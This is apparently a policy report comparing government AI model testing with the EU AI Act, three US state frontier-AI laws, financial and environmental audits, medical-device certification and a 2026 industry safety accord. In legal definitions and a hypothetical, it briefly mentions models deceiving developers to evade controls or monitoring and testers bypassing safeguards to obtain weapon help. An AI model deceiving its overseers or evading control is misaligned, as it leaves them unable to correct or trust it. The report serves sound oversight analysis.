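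The paper also discusses a problem that the testing agreements share, which is that a model is different from a product built on it. A medical chatbot may run on another company's general model, and the FDA has noted that such models may not be medical devices themselves. When the developer updates the model, the chatbot can change without the medical company's consent, and a change control plan does little for changes that the company cannot predict. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for its reviewers to consult. A developer could refuse, as it can refuse CAISI. The FDA could then reject a device whose underlying model it cannot assess, so the developer might lose medical customers, though it could still sell the model for every other use.

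## What do binding AI laws add?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, fine its developer and have the model taken off the EU market. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws, which require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious harm. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits. None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

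### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American developers that offer such models in the EU.

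The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Its main powers are in four parts of the act, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which the Commission publishes in their current form:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to judge whether the developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents are not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
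| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate"; a request to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can enforce these requests by fining a developer that refuses access or ignores a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

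In July 2026 the Commission defined access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. UK AISI and CAISI have had similarly deep access to some models, but only because the developers agreed.

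The same regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. There must also be a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the developer has broken the act. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to block a release. A developer might challenge it in court, because the four articles don't mention interim orders. They require the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a judge would have to decide whether that covers an emergency ban.

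The procedure for fines is slower. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Before the powers took effect, the European Commission said it would rely first on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and might use the powers if those were not enough. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of them since. Article 91 does not require it to announce a request for documents, so outsiders may not hear about the first uses.

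### The code of practice and outside testers

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

Under the code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test only if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge the remaining systemic risk acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on the model.

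The developer makes these judgments first and can judge itself generously. But the AI Office can read the report, ask for the evidence behind it, and use its formal powers if the answers are poor. A developer that ignores a bad result from CAISI faces no such follow-up under the published terms of its agreement.

### When a company can assess its own product

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system by itself, but a recruitment tool that runs on one can be. The company that provides such a tool must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the EU market. In most cases the company carries out the assessment itself:

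| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, migration and most other listed uses | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever that law names, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

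Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a biometrics company that applies the standards may assess itself or choose a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Under *Annex VII*, the assessor examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, then keeps checking the quality management. For the few systems that need a notified body, its certificate works much like an approval, as it does for medical devices.

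Self-assessment is weaker because the company that wants to sell a hiring tool also decides whether the tool passes. But the company must keep a file showing how it reached its conclusion and sign a declaration for which it is legally responsible, and the authorities can use both later.

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them when it came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the later dates. The postponement did not affect the powers over general-purpose models, and the new law expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission will therefore be able to examine the model inside a hiring tool for more than a year before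 the high-risk rules for the tool itself are in force.

### Three American state laws

The three state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. New York exempts academic research at its universities and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state. California's text has no such limit, so the law may apply more broadly, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

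A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. The states let the developer set its own thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses one, so a cautious company can end up with stricter legal duties than a careless one.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

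Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

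The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The others have a high threshold. For example, a cyberattack carried out with a model's help that cost a hospital group $100 million but injured nobody would probably not meet it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
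| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Largest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
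| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of any such company's yearly revenue.

New York also requires a large developer to file a statement with its contact details and main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a similar requirement takes effect in Illinois in January 2027. The filing resembles a licence, but neither law requires officials to judge whether the model is safe before accepting the statement. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

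An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Legislators dropped the ban and cut the penalties by 90%.

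### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had considered requiring them earlier. According to the California State Assembly, a draft of its bill would have started yearly audits in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. Illinois expects auditors to be ready by 2028.

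The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as a listed company does. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes.

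The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

The law's audit requirement is much closer to a financial audit than anything in the testing agreements. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so the developer writes many of the criteria. A developer that promises only to "consider" the results of outside tests will find it easier to pass than one that promises to delay a release. The law also doesn't require the auditor to test any model, so an auditor could find that a developer followed all its procedures even if its safeguards were easy to defeat.

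The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no set of standards like the one financial auditors use. Illinois does not create a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors either. Even the attorney general may get only a redacted report, since developers can remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

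A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, and an auditor's finding would be useful evidence that the framework was broken. The effect of a bad report may depend largely on how customers, insurers and investors react, as with a material weakness in a company's accounts.

### Federal attempts to override the states

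The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. Congress could still override them, and California's law expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

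### One finding under four laws

Suppose CAISI tells an American developer on March 1, 2028, that CAISI's testers can bypass a new model's safeguards and get detailed help making a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on March 15. It is a large developer under all three state laws, the model counts as a systemic risk in the EU, and the company has signed the code of practice. Nobody outside the test has used the bypass.

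None of the four laws requires the company to report an incident at this point. The states' definitions of an incident don't include a defeated safeguard, and a serious incident under the EU act involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. No published rule requires CAISI to tell the AI Office or the states. The authorities with legal powers may therefore not know about the finding during the two weeks when it matters most.

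The company does have to publish a transparency report by March 15. All three states require one before or at release, summarising the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far it involved third-party evaluators. The summary should cover the result of CAISI's test if the test was part of those assessments, but if the company treats it as a separate favour to the government, it could argue that the result need not appear. The company can also leave out details that would help attackers, as long as it explains the redaction as far as it safely can. But it may not mislead, so claiming that the safeguards had withstood all outside testing would expose it to a penalty in each state.

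No state official can use these laws to stop the release. What the attorneys general can do afterwards depends on the company's framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model with weak protection against biological misuse, going ahead would break all three laws. The penalties would total at most $3 million if each state counted one first violation. If the company promises in its framework only to consider outside findings, there may be no violation.

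In Europe, the company has a stronger duty to act before March 15. The act requires it to reduce systemic risks, and the code requires it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could repair the safeguards, delay the release, or conclude that other protections, such as monitoring accounts, are enough. Its report to the AI Office should explain that choice.

If the AI Office heard about the finding on March 1, it could ask for CAISI's report and demand access to the model the same day. Testing the bypass in two weeks would be feasible, since UK AISI and CAISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 in one week. A formal restriction would be harder to complete in time. The act gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). That law normally allows a company at least ten working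 days to respond, which would take the case to March 15, though it makes an exception for urgent cases.

The Commission could instead seek an interim order. It would have to argue that the company was already breaking its duty to reduce a risk it knew about. The company would reply that it still had days left to repair the safeguards and had not yet put anything on the market. The Commission's case would be much stronger on March 15 if the company released the model unrepaired. Even a successful order would cover only the EU, so American customers could still use the model.

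Suppose the company releases the model without fixing the bypass, and in June someone uses it to make a toxin that seriously injures 60 people. The company must report this critical safety incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If more people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The EU's code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company was at least negligent, and CAISI's warning from March would help it do so. In Illinois, the next auditor could check whether the decision to release the model followed the company's framework, and the public might first learn of the warning from a redacted copy of that audit.

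## How well do audits and certification catch failures?

In a large randomised experiment in India, auditors told the truth far more often once the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because research on American audit inspections and on recalled AI medical devices shows only correlations, and the best-known failures are single cases. People remember those cases because they went wrong, and they don't show how often the prospect of an audit deters fraud. The failures are still worth studying because the examiners involved had firmer formal rights than CAISI or UK AISI has.

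### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards did little. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

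Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
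- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules to check how honest ordinary audits were. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, including 73% that were just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). The engineers found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

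Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

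The most polluting factories had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The results may also not carry over to other industries. An engineer can check a pollution reading with standard equipment, but AI testers have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The results convinced Gujarat to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator can choose.

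### Does inspecting auditors improve their work?

The PCAOB has to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, which leaves researchers without an obvious comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used foreign auditors that the PCAOB could not inspect. Some governments, including China's for many years, did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients were listed in the United States.

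Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate profits less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the change. But governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, and countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways. This is good correlational evidence, but weaker than if auditors had been chosen for inspection at random.

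The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB has largely limited its public reports to the most serious kinds of deficiency, a choice that its *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* traces to the board's early days.

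The rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have swung widely, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
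| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Across all firms the rate was much higher, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate how common the problems are among all audits.

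The drop to 8% could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% over three years. The chance that the last fall was a sampling accident is about 1 in 6,000, but it could still reflect a change in how inspectors selected or judged audits rather than a change in the audits themselves. In 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study of that year's smaller improvement, but it published no such explanation for the larger one.

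The article also notes that the four firms' reports have three different dates between May and July 2026, while the previous year's all had the same date. One possible reason is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings from their drafts. The law allows firms to contest a draft and keeps the process secret, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, presents the lower rates as meaningful progress but cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Both explanations could be partly right, since the firms had already improved the year before. But to reassure investors with lower rates, a regulator has to show that its inspections are still as thorough as before.

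### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large profits from business handled by partners in Asia. EY audited it for about a decade and gave its accounts unqualified opinions. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not do this for large sums that Wirecard claimed to keep at a Singapore bank. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the money. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important clients.

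EY failed to obtain independent evidence that it was entitled to seek when it audited Wirecard, though it also faced forged documents. Wirecard chose and paid EY, as German law allowed, and an auditor in that position may be slow to accuse a valuable client. But nobody has shown that EY overlooked the fraud to keep the business.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, made matters worse. After the Financial Times published allegations against Wirecard in early 2019, BaFin banned investors for two months from betting on a further fall in the company's shares. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. BaFin treated the company's critics as the more urgent problem even though it did not depend on Wirecard for its income.

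### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Many of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. In March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss. Frightened customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

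Supervisors had already identified many weaknesses at the bank. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings to the bank and its parent company since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. That was about three times the average for a bank of its size, according to Reuters' *Red flags galore* (2023). Supervisors began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

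SVB's supervisors were public employees with access to the bank's records and the power to seek binding orders. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The automatic restrictions Congress had created for weak banks didn't help, because they depend on a bank's capital, and SVB's reported capital looked adequate until it failed. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has since examined whether other warning signs should force regulators to act early.

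People still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been active enough but had focused on management processes instead of the risks that made the bank fail. The Federal Reserve's inspector general criticised the supervisory staff more than the original review had, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

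In September 2026, Bowman announced the first results of a new independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Supervisors had known about the bank's main vulnerabilities for at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes (*Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). The results reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators had warned that the new review might shift blame away from the deregulation Bowman had voted for. Still, all these accounts agree that supervisors identified serious problems and didn't get them fixed in time.

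Supervision had failed in the same way before SVB. According to the Federal Reserve, a 2011 inspector general's study of 35 smaller failed banks found that many examiners had recognised the main risks but had not forced the banks' boards to deal with them soon enough. The study covered only banks that failed, so it can't show how often examiners stepped in early and saved one.

### PIP breast implants

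The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to more than 300,000 women worldwide. To cut costs, it secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its paperwork. French officials discovered this in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, and took the implants off the market. A court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

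The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had been PIP's notified body since 1997. PIP chose and paid it. The checks did not normally involve testing finished implants. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU's Court of Justice, and announced all of them in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records, where purchases of the wrong silicone might have shown up.

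In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left each country to decide when patients could claim damages from a notified body.

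That June, Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients. French courts were harsher, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. For women who had relied on the certificate, the chance of recovering anything from the certifier depended largely on where they sued.

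Like EY, the notified body had a commercial reason not to be too demanding. But even a strict inspector who followed the usual procedure could have missed the fraud, because PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The rules were too weak, and the EU later tightened them by requiring unannounced visits.

In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a public warning letter about how it made its saline implants. The letter gave European authorities a reason to look more closely at the company, although it did not concern industrial silicone. PIP's implants stayed on sale in Europe for another ten years.

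### Recalls of AI medical devices

Few AI medical devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices on the American market up to December 2025 and linked 34 of them to a trial. Only three trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured accuracy. The search relied on trial numbers in FDA documents and on published papers, so it could have missed some trials.

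The picture is more favourable if any clinical study counts. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that about half of the devices had a reported clinical study, while a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Most of these studies used existing patient data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. After adjusting for several other factors, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could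 not confirm the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, mostly the same ones, and counted 43 that companies had recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

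Devices without a clinical study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one. But companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found a much weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. They estimated that a typical device's chance of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

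A recall is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a device was poor or that its maker was watching closely and reported a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more customers and better systems for noticing faults. The studies give regulators a good reason to ask for more evidence before sale, but they don't prove that doing so would prevent recalls.

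### Which of these problems affect government testers?

CAISI and UK AISI don't take fees from the developers they test, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. But payment mattered there because a factory that disliked an auditor's report could hire somebody else next time. Factories in the experiment could not get rid of their auditors, but an AI developer can keep its next model away from the testers, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A tester who hopes to see the next model therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting its developer. There is no public evidence that either body has softened a finding, or that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of one.

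The testers often have better access than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP, and they run their own tests. But before release, they have to trust that the developer has given them the model it will sell. A developer could cheat by supplying a safer version, much as PIP could prepare for an announced visit. No developer is known to have done this, and testers could look for differences after release.

Nobody routinely repeats the testers' work in the way the engineers did in Gujarat. Outsiders can rerun some of CAISI's tests on Chinese open-weight models, but they can't test an unreleased American model, and because CAISI has halted publication, they usually have no result to check. The PCAOB at least publishes a deficiency rate that sceptics can question.

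Government AI testing has weaker standards than any of these older systems. TÜV Rheinland's examination of PIP was too narrow, but it could have refused to issue a certificate. CAISI and UK AISI have no published pass mark, so a model can't fail their tests. Customers who read that a government institute tested a model may be more reassured than the institute intended.

The most serious problem for government testers is the one at SVB, where supervisors recorded weaknesses and the bank didn't fix them. The Federal Reserve was too slow to pursue a binding order. CAISI can't pursue one at all, so more accurate tests won't solve this problem by themselves. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution after their auditors became more honest, but they also knew that the regulator could cut off their electricity.

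## What would turn the agreements into a basis for audits?

The testing agreements could supply evidence for an audit, but somebody else would have to provide the criteria, the formal opinion and the consequences. Here is how the agreements compare with the other systems on the five questions:

| System | Who can compel access? | Against what standard? | Who learns the result? | What must follow a bad result? | Who enforces it? |
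|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Nobody | No published pass mark | The developer and parts of government | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |
| Audit of a US listed company | The law requires an audit, and the auditor can withhold an opinion | Accounting rules | Anyone | A modified opinion, which the SEC's staff generally don't accept | The SEC and stock exchanges |
| US bank supervision | Bank examiners | Banking law and the "unsafe or unsound" test | The bank and its supervisor, though final orders are normally public | Correction, with an order possible | The banking agencies and the courts |
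| US approval of drugs and high-risk devices | The FDA, which can refuse an application that lacks evidence | Safety and effectiveness | The company and the FDA, though many decisions are public | No lawful sale | The FDA and the courts |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The European Commission | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer and the Commission | The developer must reduce the risk | The Commission, through fines and restrictions |

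The agreements supply access to unreleased models, testers who know how to attack them, and methods for scoring the results. A financial auditor who can't value an oil field may rely on an engineer's estimate, after checking the engineer's qualifications, ties to the company, data and methods. An AI auditor could use a government test in the same way. The auditor would need a report that identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on, the attacks the testers tried, how long they had, and what happened when they retested after a repair. NIST has not said whether a developer may pass such a report from CAISI to an auditor.

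### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary AI safety accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee.

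The accord's signatories differ slightly from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May, so their auditors may have no CAISI results to use.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed some on December 3, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* give the main ones:

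- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It will also announce a process for introducing its internal controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The companies also promised cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

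The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to judge whether the company's controls worked, but in December it became monitoring safety. An auditor who monitors a model every day becomes one of those controls, and is then a poor judge of whether they work. American law bars a listed company's auditor from taking over its internal audit work for much the same reason.

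Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the companies have not defined who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that a firm could help design a developer's safeguards and then assess them. Her firm sells this kind of assessment and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements. But she is right about the gap. The Illinois audit law fills part of it by barring financial ties between auditor and developer.

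The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), although its leaders have warned companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never commissioned one. However, Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. It would also be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "aim" for something.

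Supporters answer that the accord is only a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The task force is also building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

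The accord adds to the testing agreements by creating a paying market for auditors and ensuring that directors, as well as engineers, hear about a bad result. But the announced commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings, so customers and investors may learn no more than they do from CAISI.

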